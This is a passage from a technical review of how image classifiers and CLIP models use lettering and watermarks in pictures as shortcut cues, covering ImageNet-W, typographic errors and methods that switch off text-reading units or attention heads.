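For the text experiment, Hernandez and colleagues took ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 training images each and wrote the correct class name in the top left corner of half the images. They trained a ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, from scratch on these images. Then they wrote a random class name on each of 1,000 test images. The network classified 58.8 per cent of these correctly, compared with 69.9 per cent on non-spurious data. If all ten names were equally likely, about 100 test images had the correct name, so accuracy on the other 900 could have been as low as 54 per cent.

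The presence of text was useless for this task, because half the images in every class had a word on them. The network had to use the content of the text, if only to tell ten fixed words apart. It may have done so by their length and overall shape, without recognising any letters.

MILAN's descriptions of 300 of the 1,024 units examined (29 per cent) contained "text", "word" or "letter". About 1 per cent of units in a late layer of Lu and Wang's ordinary ResNet-50 were word-selective, but the two criteria are too different for a direct comparison. Hernandez and colleagues give no count for the same ResNet18 trained without the added words. They did make such a comparison for faces, using MILAN to find 213 face-selective units in networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 142 in networks trained on a version with blurred faces. Blurring all the lettering in ImageNet might likewise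 leave many text units in place.

To reduce the network's reliance on the written names, Hernandez and colleagues switched off text units one after another, starting with those that reduced validation accuracy least when switched off alone. With 13 units off, accuracy on the misleading test images rose by 4.9 points, which is 44 per cent of the gap between 58.8 and 69.9. Applying the same procedure to all units, whatever their descriptions, raised accuracy by less than 1 point. The descriptions therefore provided useful information that validation accuracy did not.

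However, Hernandez and colleagues settled on 13 units by looking at the misleading test images, which someone repairing a real classifier would not usually have. They also tried stopping at the last point before validation accuracy fell for good. This rule removed eight units and gained 3.1 points, or 31 of the 1,000 test images. This smaller gain is the fairer estimate of what the method can do, and it comes from a single trained network.

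### Why removing more units did not help

The order of the deletions probably limited the gain. The validation images were a held-out tenth of the training data, so about half of them had the correct name written on them. Switching off a unit essential for telling the names apart would lower accuracy on these images, so the procedure would rank that unit as important and delete it late.

The early deletions could still help because the names agree with the object in the validation images and usually conflict with it in the test images. Suppose the object adds 3 to the logit of the true class, and the written name adds 3.5 to the logit of the class it names. If deleting a few units reduces the name's contribution to 2.5, an image with the correct name is still easy to classify, since the true class has a logit of 5.5 instead of 6.5. But on an image with the wrong name, the true class now wins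 by 3 to 2.5 instead of losing by 3 to 3.5.

A better ranking might compare how removing each unit affects accuracy on the two halves of the validation set. Units whose removal lowers accuracy only on images with names are the most likely to carry the shortcut. This ranking would not need misleading labels, but with 300 candidates, other units may compensate for the loss of any single one.

Some text units probably also help the network recognise objects, so removing them would make it less accurate. If some of the 300 units detect strokes rather than letters, the network may rely on them to recognise thin-lined objects. The losses on insects suggested this for Prince and colleagues' AlexNet.

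### How far to trust the descriptions

MILAN's descriptions may also be wrong. In an example from Hernandez and colleagues, a person described a unit as "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects", while MILAN described it as "Noodle dishes". In another network, a person described a unit as "sign or monument, keyboard", while MILAN's description began with a sewer cover and repeated "text on a sign". A search for the word "text" would count this unit, although a keyboard and a sewer cover may have little in common beyond a regular pattern of small raised shapes.

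The human descriptions are not a reliable standard either. On a measure of similarity in meaning, MILAN's agreement with people was 0.35 for a ResNet152 trained on ImageNet, while people's average agreement with each other was 0.21. People may have chosen different words for the same thing, or the images that activated a unit may have had no obvious common property.

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, object to this kind of test for another reason. People see only the images that activate a unit most, so agreement with them shows that a description fits those images, not that it explains the unit's behaviour in general. CoSy instead gives the description to an image generator and measures how strongly the generated pictures activate the unit. One of its scores is

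$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{a\in A_0}\sum_{b\in A_1}\mathbf{1}[a<b]$$

where $A_0$ contains the unit's activations on $n$ ordinary photographs and $A_1$ those on $m$ generated pictures. The AUC is the share of all pairs in which the generated picture gives the higher activation, so 0.5 is what one would expect by chance.

Kopf and colleagues checked the method on output units, whose correct descriptions are the names of their classes. For ResNet18, the average AUC was 0.98 with the correct description and 0.47 with a random one. They also compared several description methods and found that descriptions were generally less accurate for units in lower layers than for those in higher layers. This is a reason for caution about the 300 text units, since Hernandez and colleagues searched ResNet18 from its first layer upwards.

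CoSy would not settle whether these units detect letters. Generated pictures of "words and letters" also contain many strokes, so a stroke detector could score highly. The pictures could show that a description is completely wrong, but telling a letter detector from a stroke detector would still require something like false fonts and scattered strokes.

### The watermark on cardboard boxes

Researchers first had to notice the text in ImageNet's "carton" class, because nobody had planted it. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), Anders, Weber and colleagues developed a way to search large datasets for such cases. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his examiner's body language.

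The method makes a heatmap for each image by passing the score of its class back through the network. Each unit divides its share of the score among its inputs roughly in proportion to what they contributed. For example, a unit with a share of 6 and two inputs that contributed 2 and 1 would pass back 4 and 2. The method then clusters the heatmaps of each class and calculates how clearly the clusters separate. A high value suggests that the network recognises some of the images in an unusual way, and a person can then inspect those images. An earlier version, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), exposed a classifier that used a source tag on the photographs to recognise horses.

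*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that this kind of analysis showed VGG-16 recognised cartons by Chinese characters, which are usually in the centre of the picture. Many carton images also have a domain name or a timestamp in the bottom right corner, but the usual cropping to the centre would remove much of that text.

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) present the watermark as a new discovery, but they were the ones who measured its effect on a wide range of models. They report that the characters name a carton factory or a contact person there. The watermark appears on many carton training images but on none of the validation images. This may partly explain why ResNet-50 recognised only 48 per cent of the validation cartons, compared with 76 per cent of validation images overall.

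To test other models, Li and colleagues created ImageNet-W by printing a semi-transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated three times, across the centre of all 50,000 validation images. On average, the models they tested lost 10.7 percentage points of accuracy overall and gained 26.7 points on images of cartons. The table shows the results for some of these models.

| Model | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Change in accuracy on cartons (points) |
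|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −26.7 | +40 |
| ResNet-50 trained with CutMix | −14.8 | +22 |
| ViT-B/32 | −8.7 | +34 |
| ViT-L/16 | −6.2 | +34 |
| ViT-H/14 with MAE pretraining | −3.5 | +30 |
| ViT-H/14 pretrained on 3.6 billion images (SWAG) | −3.1 | +18 |

CutMix pastes pieces of one training image into another, the ViT models are vision transformers, and MAE trains a network to fill in hidden parts of images. The two columns measure different things. ViT-L/16 lost far less accuracy overall than ResNet-50 but gained nearly as much on cartons, so it still used the watermark as evidence for a carton but was presumably better at recognising other objects despite the watermark. Models trained on images with captions also gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. The carton figures are rough because each class has 50 validation images, so a single image changes the accuracy by 2 points.

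With the watermark, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 26.7 percentage points, but the average probability it gave to carton rose by only 7.6 points, so a shift toward carton does not explain the whole loss. The watermark probably also covered useful details and increased the scores of other classes.

A brief search found no retest of ImageNet-W on classifiers from 2025 or 2026. More recent work has instead added watermarks to new training sets. *MiMu* (2025) added them to ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, and found that models relied less on watermarks than on backgrounds. This confirms that networks can learn to use watermarks as a cue, but it does not show whether newer ImageNet classifiers still respond to the watermark found in carton images.

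### Script, strokes or meaning

Li and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 with other watermarks.

| Watermark | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Change in accuracy on cartons (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Shortcut" in Chinese, three times | −26.6 | +40 |
| The numbers one to six in Chinese | −6.1 | +22 |
| "Shortcut" in Korean, twice | −12.3 | +34 |
| "Shortcut" in Japanese | −2.7 | +18 |
| "Shortcut" in English | −6.4 | +8 |
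| The letters a to l | −5.5 | +4 |
| "Shortcut" in Arabic | −7.8 | +4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the presence of the watermark matters rather than its content. The results clearly support the claim that content doesn't matter, since the word for "shortcut" has nothing to do with boxes. But the cue is not text in general, because English and Arabic watermarks added only two to four cartons out of 50. They also observe that the effect is stronger when the watermark looks more like the one in the training images, with complex Chinese characters.

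The Korean result suggests that the network responds to dense blocks of strokes in a row rather than to Chinese characters specifically. However, the Chinese numbers, which have very few strokes, had a larger effect on cartons than the English word did. Testing invented characters with the same density of strokes would help show how much the effect depends on the script.

### Other classes that respond to lettering

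Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, looked for other classes with the same problem. They took 998 ImageNet images and added random strings of seven Chinese, Latin or Hindi characters or digits. For each class in each of 20 networks, they calculated an AUC that measures how reliably the class's logit was higher for marked images than for unmarked ones.

The Chinese strings had by far the strongest effect. The affected classes included monitor, broom, apron and safe, none of which has a natural connection with Chinese writing. In GoogLeNet, the strings strongly affected the logits of up to 285 of the 1,000 classes. This number includes logits that consistently fell, and a change in a logit does not necessarily change the classification.

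Classes that naturally go with text, such as web site and book jacket, responded most to the other three kinds of string. Adding the same kind of lettering to unrelated photographs raised the scores of both classes, which is some of the most direct evidence that they share a text feature. Random strings have no meaning, so the content of the text cannot explain the result, but a feature that responds to strokes could still explain it. The paper does not single out menu as one of the classes that responded most.

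Bykov and colleagues regard the response to Chinese characters as a fault but do not say the same of the other text detectors. This seems reasonable for book jackets, although a broom in a photograph with a Latin watermark is still not a book jacket, just as one in a photograph with a Chinese watermark is not a carton. The features differ in how useful they are for recognizing their classes in ordinary photographs.

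### Removing the cue

Bykov and colleagues also tried leaving out the units that responded most to Chinese characters. They took a DenseNet-161 trained on ImageNet, kept it fixed, and trained a new final layer on its activations for Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 object classes. Leaving out 0.5 per cent of the units in the last hidden layer, or about 11 of 2,208, considerably reduced the new classes' sensitivity to the characters. Leaving out up to 10 per cent had no significant effect on accuracy.

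This looks more successful than deleting 13 of MILAN's text units, but the methods differ in important ways. Bykov and colleagues ranked units by their response to the watermark, using the same photographs with and without it, and trained the final layer after the deletion. Hernandez and colleagues ranked units by their effect on validation accuracy and left the remaining weights unchanged. One study also measured the sensitivity of logits and the other measured errors on misleading images, so the results are on different scales.

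Li and colleagues added random Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters to training photographs of all classes and retrained the last layer of ResNet-50. This reduced the model's drop in accuracy on ImageNet-W from 25.4 to 5.8 percentage points, and its gain in accuracy on the carton class from 30 to 14.

They warn that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another. Training on images with altered textures, for example, increased the gain on cartons from 30 to 36 points, but this is a difference of three images, and the overall loss on ImageNet-W hardly changed. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) provides better evidence from a ResNet-50 trained to classify birds in images where the background and a faint "© PHOTOSTOCK" watermark usually agreed with the label. Making the background useless as a cue lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent. Making the watermark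 useless lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading background from 91.9 to 86.2 per cent. Removing both cues raised accuracy on the most difficult group from 66.5 to 98.2 per cent.

### Words that name the class and marks that accompany it

In the MILAN experiment, the network needed to know which word was on the image. On cartons, it was enough to recognise a kind of mark that rarely appears elsewhere. Suppose a quarter of the roughly 1,300 training images of cartons had a Chinese watermark, compared with one in 10,000 of all other images. A marked image would then be a carton 72 per cent of the time. The mark would justify adding

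$$\ln\frac{0.25}{0.0001} \approx 7.8$$

to the logit of carton relative to the other classes. A Latin watermark on just as many cartons would be worth much less, because Latin lettering also appears on menus, packets, street signs and many other things.

The content of the original watermarks was relevant, since a person who can read Chinese could guess from a factory's name that the picture shows a carton. The network did not have to learn to read the name, because the Chinese script alone already predicted the label well. Even for a network that could read it, the name would be an unreliable cue, because the same factory could print its name on a photograph of a goldfish.

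Ordinary validation can miss both kinds of shortcut. In the MILAN experiment, the validation images had the same helpful words as the training images, so reading the words improved the score. ImageNet's validation cartons have no watermark, so the only hint of the shortcut is a rather low accuracy on one class out of 1,000.

The watermark can also create a class group. If the same units raise the logits of carton, broom, apron and safe, these classes share a text feature, much as web site and book jacket may. Bykov and colleagues measured the logits of each class separately, so they did not establish whether the units are the same. Such a group might exist because sellers put watermarks on photographs of all kinds of goods. The shared feature would then reflect where the pictures came from rather than what they show.

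## Image models trained on captions, which also read the text

ResNet-50 could use the watermark on cartons without recognising any word in it. Recognising words is more useful for a model trained on captions, because captions often repeat words that appear in the picture. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in early 2021 after training it on 400 million images with captions.

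### Matching pictures with captions

CLIP consists of an image encoder $f$, which turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers, and a text encoder $g$, which does the same with a caption $t$. The similarity between picture and caption is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$s(x,t)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(t)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(t)\rVert}$$

In each training step, CLIP receives a batch of $N$ pictures and their captions and has to match them. The loss for picture $i$ is

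$$L_i=-\ln\frac{e^{\kappa s(x_i,t_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\kappa s(x_i,t_j)}}$$

where $\kappa$ is a scale factor that training also adjusts. A second term does the same for each caption and all the pictures. This is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier, with the captions in the batch taking the place of the classes. To use CLIP as a classifier afterwards, one writes a caption for every class, such as "a photo of a menu", and chooses the class whose caption is most similar to the picture.

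Reading the text in a picture helps much more with matching captions than with predicting ImageNet's labels. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) found text in 54.6 per cent of the pictures in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images. In a batch of 8,192 image-caption pairs, a size they used for training, about 4,470 pictures would contain text. Even if every caption revealed whether its picture contained text, text presence could reduce the loss on a picture with text only from 9.01 to 8.41, whereas it removed more than four fifths of the loss in the earlier example with three text classes in ImageNet. But if a caption repeats the title on a book jacket, a network that recognises the title may be able to pick out the right caption from all 8,192.

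### How often captions repeat the lettering

Lin and colleagues ran a text recognition program on LAION-2B and compared the words it found with the captions. A third of the pictures shared at least one word with their caption. About 15 per cent of caption words also appeared in the picture, or 30 per cent allowing for small recognition errors.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, checked 500 pairs from LAION by hand and asked what in the picture matched the caption.

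| What matches the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The visual content, in a picture without text | 46.7% |
| The visual content, in a picture with unrelated text | 9.8% |
| Both the visual content and the text | 19.1% |
| Only the text | 20.7% |
| Nothing | 3.7% |

Many of the pictures in which only the text matched were book covers. The sample size was 500, so the true share of text-only matches could be anywhere from about 17 to 24 per cent.

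CLIP may have raised these figures, because LAION's creators used its similarity scores to decide which pairs to keep, and pictures with text tend to score higher. In CC12M, whose creators did not filter it with CLIP, Lin and colleagues found text in 37 per cent of pictures, and only 6 per cent of caption words appeared in the picture.

They also erased the lettering from LAION pictures by filling it in from the surroundings. The average similarity between picture and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297. When they instead erased areas in the shape of another picture's lettering, it fell only to 0.326. Because $\kappa$ is about 100 in OpenAI's released models, the difference of 0.029 reduces the odds of the right caption against a caption whose similarity is unchanged by a factor of about 17.

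To test how captions that repeat the text in a picture affect training, Lin and colleagues trained several CLIP models on 3 million image-caption pairs each. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, the model trained on randomly chosen pairs classified 20.4 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly. Accuracy was 19.3 per cent when every training picture contained text but no caption repeated it, and 1.2 per cent when at least 80 per cent of the words in each caption also appeared in its picture. Text in the pictures therefore did little harm by itself, but the model trained on captions that repeated it could barely recognise objects. These captions were also shorter on average, which may account for some of the loss.

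Learning to read also has benefits. Lin and colleagues trained two versions of BLIP, a related model that can answer questions about pictures. They trained one on random picture-caption pairs and the other on pairs whose pictures all contained text. The second version did better on questions that require reading (19.1 per cent, against 15.4 for the first) but worse on general questions (68.9 per cent, against 71.1).

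### The spider unit and the apple labelled "iPod"

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examines individual units in CLIP. One responds to a photograph of a spider, to the written word "spider" and to Spider-Man, whether in costume or drawn. According to OpenAI, another responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and activating it can make CLIP label a dog as a piggy bank.

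These units respond to the meaning of text and connect a word with the thing it names, so they do not necessarily make menus and web sites more alike. A book jacket with the title "Spiders" would share a feature with a photograph of a spider, but not with the jacket of a book about tax.

The connection between words and subjects also causes *typographic errors*, in which CLIP labels a picture according to misleading words in it. In the best-known example, CLIP correctly labelled an apple as a Granny Smith, but after Goh and colleagues attached a piece of paper with the word "iPod" to the apple, CLIP labelled it as an iPod with near certainty.

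This does not show that CLIP mistakes the apple for an iPod, because the test allows only one class name as an answer and no name on the list describes an apple with a note attached. More descriptive captions considerably reduce such errors. The near-certain probability is also only relative to the other names. With $\kappa=100$, a similarity of 0.30 for "iPod" and 0.25 for "Granny Smith" makes iPod 148 times as probable. This objection concerns what the model represents, but anyone who uses CLIP with a fixed list of classes will still get the wrong label.

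### Where CLIP picks up the lettering

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for the objection. They studied OpenCLIP models whose image encoders are vision transformers. These encoders process the patches of the image and a *class token*, an extra position that gathers information from the patches and provides the final output. Each attention head sends the class token a weighted average of the signals $v_j$ from all positions, $\sum_j a_j v_j$, where the weights $a_j$ add up to one.

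Hufe and colleagues printed the name of a wrong class on each picture in ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. At every layer, they trained one linear classifier to predict the printed name from the class token and another to predict the object. Accuracy for the name was low in early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99 per cent in the final layer of every model. Accuracy for the object improved gradually. The class token therefore carries information about both. As in the MILAN experiment with written labels, telling a fixed set of names apart may require only their overall shapes.

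To find the heads responsible, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the image patches fell on the text. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, had unusually high scores. Their method, Dyslexify, switches heads off one at a time, starting with the highest score, and skips any that do not improve accuracy on pictures with misleading words. It stops when accuracy on ordinary pictures has fallen by 1 percentage point or when ten heads in a row have brought no improvement. In the models tested, it switched off at most 10.1 per cent of the heads.

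### Features that respond to any lettering

An attention head may attend strongly to lettering but pass on little information about it. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore studied what each head passes on in five OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B. For the last fifth of the layers, they used unlabeled ImageNet photographs to train a variant of a sparse autoencoder with a separate dictionary for each head, so every feature belongs to one head.

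Their first measure, the *clarity score*, is the average similarity between the pictures that activate a feature:

$$\text{CS}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\cos\big(f(x_i),f(x_j)\big)$$

The score is high when CLIP represents a feature's pictures as similar, as it does for a mallard feature. A lettering feature scores low because its pictures may have nothing in common except the lettering.

The second measure requires pictures with added text in a known place. If $g_j$ is the match between a feature and the signal from patch $j$, the feature receives $b=\sum_j a_jg_j$ from its head. The effect of slightly increasing the head's attention to patch $j$ is

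$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial s_j}=a_j(g_j-b)$$

where $s_j$ is the attention score before the softmax. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.6 to a patch with lettering and 0.4 to a patch with a cat. For a feature that matches only the lettering, with $g=1$ there and 0 on the cat, $b$ is 0.6 and the effects are 0.24 for the lettering and −0.24 for the cat. For a feature that matches only the cat, the signs are reversed. Dyslexify's attention score would be 0.6 in both cases. Liu and colleagues keep only the positive effects and calculate

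$$\text{nTAS}=\frac{T}{T+T'}$$

where $T$ is the average effect over patches with lettering and $T'$ the average over the other patches. The result is 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. A head's score on either measure is the average over its features.

In the smallest model, two text features had nTAS values of 0.92 and clarity scores of 0.23 and 0.27, while two object features had nTAS values of 0.07 and 0.08 and clarity scores of about 0.7. The text features were active on product labels, book typography, stock-photo watermarks and engraved plaques, and the effects were concentrated on the letters. This is the clearest direct evidence so far of a feature for text presence, because the pictures are otherwise unrelated. However, it comes from a few selected features and the four pictures that most activated each one, and such pictures can be misleading.

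Liu and colleagues found similar features in the image encoders of three models that answer questions about pictures, and they mention menus among the pictures that activate these features. At least one of these pictures appears to be an out-of-order notice for a touch-screen menu, so the pictures may not include the kind of menu in ImageNet's class.

The low clarity scores also suggest that these text features do not form a text cluster, since CLIP's final output does not place their pictures close together. Liu and colleagues give no clarity score for random pairs, so it is harder to judge how far apart the pictures are.

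### Script, single words and strokes

When Liu and colleagues replaced the added words with scrambled glyphs, the ranking of the heads by nTAS hardly changed in the smallest model (correlation 0.98) and remained similar in a larger one, ViT-H/14 (0.79). The heads therefore respond to the form of writing, whether or not it is readable.

They then tested how well the rankings predicted the benefit of switching off each head. In ViT-H/14, rankings based on real words correlated with the benefit at 0.35, while those based on texture patches or blank borders reached at most 0.18. In the smallest model, blank borders predicted the benefit nearly as well as words did (0.55 and 0.57), so some of its "text" heads may respond to borders in general. None of the controls tested strokes that do not form characters, such as those in a fence.

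Individual features within these heads are often more specific. Liu and colleagues printed 100 different words on photographs and found the ten pictures that most activated each text feature. In a late layer of the smallest model, 69 per cent of text features had the same word on at least five of their ten pictures. If the words had made no difference, this would happen for only about two features in a million. So a head can respond to the presence of text while its features distinguish between words. These features need not represent meaning, since one groups pictures with the similar names "Tamron" and "Tabor".

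This specificity can also make the clarity score misleading. CLIP places pictures with the same word close together, so a text feature can appear to have a clear visual subject. When only five words appeared in the test pictures, the correlation between the clarity ranking and the benefit of switching off a head fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in the smallest model and from 0.28 to zero in ViT-H/14. The correlation did not fall when Liu and colleagues used DINOv2, which learned without captions, to compare the same pictures.

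The dictionary is not essential for finding the heads. Ranking them directly by the effects on attention worked slightly better than nTAS. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), the same group had already found heads without a trained dictionary by testing random directions in each head's output.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar separation with icons for abstract words. For an icon without lettering, the circuit for a word such as "angry" ran through features for concrete things such as fire. For icons with written words, a separate route led from simple visual features to features for text.

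### Accuracy after switching off the heads

Liu and colleagues suppressed a head by zeroing its attention from the class token to all patches. They selected heads by either measure and compared the results with Dyslexify and with Defense-Prefix, which adds a learned piece of text to the class captions. The table shows average accuracy over the five models. ImageNet-100 has ordinary pictures, and the other sets have pictures with misleading words. "Gated" means the method suppresses a head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on ordinary photographs.

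| Method | ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100-Text-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| nTAS | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Clarity score, gated | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
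| nTAS, gated | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 |

The largest gain was 46.9 percentage points, for ViT-H/14 on Disentangling. The largest loss on ordinary pictures was 3.3 points, for the biggest model with heads selected by clarity score, although the abstract gives the loss as up to 1 per cent. Gating reduced the 3.3-point loss to 0.4 points.

The choice of heads matters. When Liu and colleagues switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the late layers, average accuracy on pictures with misleading words changed by −5.1 to +7.9 points, depending on the model. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 3.9 to 11.6 points.

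The advantage over Dyslexify is less certain. Disentangling has only 171 pictures and PAINT has only 110, and the Dyslexify figures come from Liu and colleagues' run of its code. Hufe and colleagues published higher results for Dyslexify, and their average of 72.2 on PAINT exceeds every PAINT average in the table. Even in Liu and colleagues' run, Dyslexify beat both ungated versions on three of the four sets with misleading words for one of the five models, ViT-L/14.

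A clear text feature may also have little influence on the answer. In InternVL3.5, one of the question-answering models, Liu and colleagues found a feature that was active on typewriter keys, keyboards, engraved bottles and stamped metal. Switching off the selected text heads in this model changed the number of correct answers by at most 3 out of 3,166.

### What suppression may cost menus and web sites

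Lettering is legitimate evidence for the classes menu and web site, so suppressing it could make them harder to recognise. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method sacrifices some ability to read text in scenes, but they leave measuring the loss to future work. They give no results for individual classes and do not list the 100 classes in their test, which may not have included menu or web site.

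Even if both classes were included, a large loss on them could barely change the average. If accuracy fell by 40 points on each and stayed the same on the other 98, the average would fall by only 0.8 points, which is within the 1-point loss that Dyslexify allows.

Gating probably does not protect these classes either. It leaves a head on when the head's output is normal for ordinary photographs, most of which contain little text. A menu full of print should produce an unusually strong output, so gating would suppress the head, just as it would for a misleading note. The small loss of accuracy from gating on ImageNet-100 may therefore mainly reflect classes without lettering.

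Hufe and colleagues recommend their models for uses in which the risk of manipulation through text outweighs the value of reading it. Accuracy changed by less than 1 point on most ordinary datasets. The only exceptions were ViT-L's losses of 1.74 points on types of aircraft and 1.17 on dishes. The aircraft loss may be chance, since the other models had no comparable loss, although aircraft often carry names and numbers that could help identify them.

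An encoder that can switch between the two kinds of evidence might avoid the trade-off. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes one that takes a written instruction along with the picture. Instructions can make it represent either the object or the words printed on it, and an instruction to ignore text made it more robust to misleading labels. But the user has to know in advance whether the text is relevant, which is difficult when the classes include both menus and apples.

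## How to tell a justified text grouping from a faulty one

Random strings of Latin letters raise ImageNet classifiers' scores for web site and book jacket, and Chinese characters raise their scores for carton. The carton effect is clearly a fault, but it is less clear whether the Latin-letter effect is one. One view is that the grouping is natural, because text is part of what a menu or a web site is. A critic could reply that it is a shortcut, since text also appears on shirts and boxes. A third view is that the text feature is neutral, like an edge detector, and only the way a classifier uses it for a particular class can be at fault.

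Four questions help decide between these positions. Is text part of what the label means? Do other features distinguish the group's members? Does the prediction stay the same when someone adds or removes text? Do people group these things the same way? The answers can differ for the same class, so a grouping may be reasonable in one respect and faulty in another.

### What the label means

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) had paid online workers decide which features are core. The features came from a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input, because the units of such networks often respond to things people can recognise. For each class, Singla and Feizi chose the five last-layer units with the highest importance, which is a unit's average activation on images assigned to the class, multiplied by its weight into the class's logit. For each unit, workers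 saw the five images that activated it most, with heatmaps of the active areas, and said whether these areas were on the main object, a separate object or the background. A majority vote of five workers decided whether the feature was core or spurious.

The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs of class and unit to be spurious, including all five for miniskirt. The pairs covered 232 classes. If other networks also recognise miniskirts mainly by their surroundings, this may help explain how lettering could make a network classify a miniskirt as a book jacket.

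Whether text counts as core or spurious depends heavily on how the question is worded. In a first trial, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious attribute as one whose removal would not change the label. Workers then called a dog's limbs spurious, because a dog is still recognisable without them. By that definition, lettering would be spurious even for book jackets, since a blank jacket is still a jacket. The final version asked about parts of the object instead, which presumably makes lettering core for book jackets but would also make print core for a printed T-shirt. The instructions gave graffiti as an example of something that is not part of a freight car, although the paint is as firmly attached to the car as print is to a shirt.

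*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the annotations to all 1,000 classes, with 4,370 core and 630 spurious pairs. One unit, which probably responds to mountains, was core for mountains, valley and volcano but spurious for Alpine ibex, ski and marmot. The unit's response is the same in all six cases, which makes it a good parallel for the neutral view of text. The annotations also cover menu, web site and book jacket, so one could check whether any unit that responds to lettering is core for these classes and spurious for others.

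A spurious feature can help a classifier. Singla and colleagues describe a photograph in which the flame helps the network to correctly label a matchstick that is mostly outside the frame. Lettering on a packet could help in the same way. The same researchers also compared correct and incorrect predictions of each class. In 84 classes, the incorrectly labelled images had stronger spurious features and weaker core features, which suggests that the spurious features caused errors. The pattern was reversed in 17 classes.

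### When lettering alone produces the label

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, use a stricter test. They call a spurious feature *harmful* if it is enough to produce a label when the object itself is absent. To find such features, they multiplied each last-layer activation by its weight into the logit of a class and looked for the main patterns of variation across that class's training images. This splits the logit into separate contributions:

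$$z_k = \text{constant} + \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}$$

where $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ is the contribution of pattern $l$ to class $k$. For each class, a person inspected ten patterns, using training images, heatmaps and an artificial image that the researchers had optimised to increase the contribution. After a second person had checked the results, 322 spurious patterns in 233 classes remained.

Several of the patterns involve text or something close to it. The quill pattern responds to handwriting, the freight car pattern to graffiti, and the hard disc pattern to a label. Neuhaus and colleagues then collected real photographs that showed the feature without the object. A ConvNeXt-L network pretrained on a much larger set of classes still labelled most of the handwriting images as quill. The paper gives the share as 71 per cent in one place and 76 per cent in another.

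These figures overstate how often handwriting in general causes the error, because Neuhaus and colleagues accepted a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers already mislabeled it. ImageNet also has no class for a page of handwriting, so a classifier that must choose one of the 1,000 labels may have no correct option. A quill is an understandable guess, although the network should give it a low probability.

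Their examples with bees avoid the second problem, because bee is an ImageNet class. Classifiers labelled photographs of bees on a bird feeder as hummingbird, so the feeder affected the prediction more than the bees did, even though a correct label was available. The equivalent for text would be a printed T-shirt that a classifier labels as a book jacket, since ImageNet's jersey class includes T-shirts.

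Adding classes might reduce such errors. ImageNet-21k, a larger version of the dataset, has separate classes for flag and flagpole, and networks trained on it were better at telling the two apart. A class for handwritten pages might similarly make networks rely less on handwriting as evidence for a quill. But ImageNet-21k also has many more images, so the extra classes may not explain the whole improvement.

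### What tells the members apart

Text that belongs to every class in a group may still cause errors within the group. Water jets appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, and Neuhaus and colleagues found that classifiers labelled many fountains with a water jet as fireboats. If lettering is more common or more prominent on book jackets than on web sites, it could similarly lead classifiers to label web sites as book jackets.

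Suppose a text feature has activation $a$ and weights $w_b$ and $w_s$ into the logits of book jacket and web site. The difference between the two logits is

$$z_b-z_s=(w_b-w_s)a+r$$

where $r$ is the difference due to all other features. With equal weights, the text feature cancels out. With weights of 0.5 and 0.3, an activation of 2 gives book jacket an advantage of 0.4, while an activation of 10 gives it an advantage of 2. A web site full of text would then need much stronger evidence from its layout than one with a single heading.

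The natural position therefore requires both a plausible definition and a network with features for page layout, folded paper or screen borders that can overcome any such advantage. High accuracy on ordinary photographs is some evidence that the network has these features, but which classes in the group it confuses is more informative.

### Whether people group by lettering

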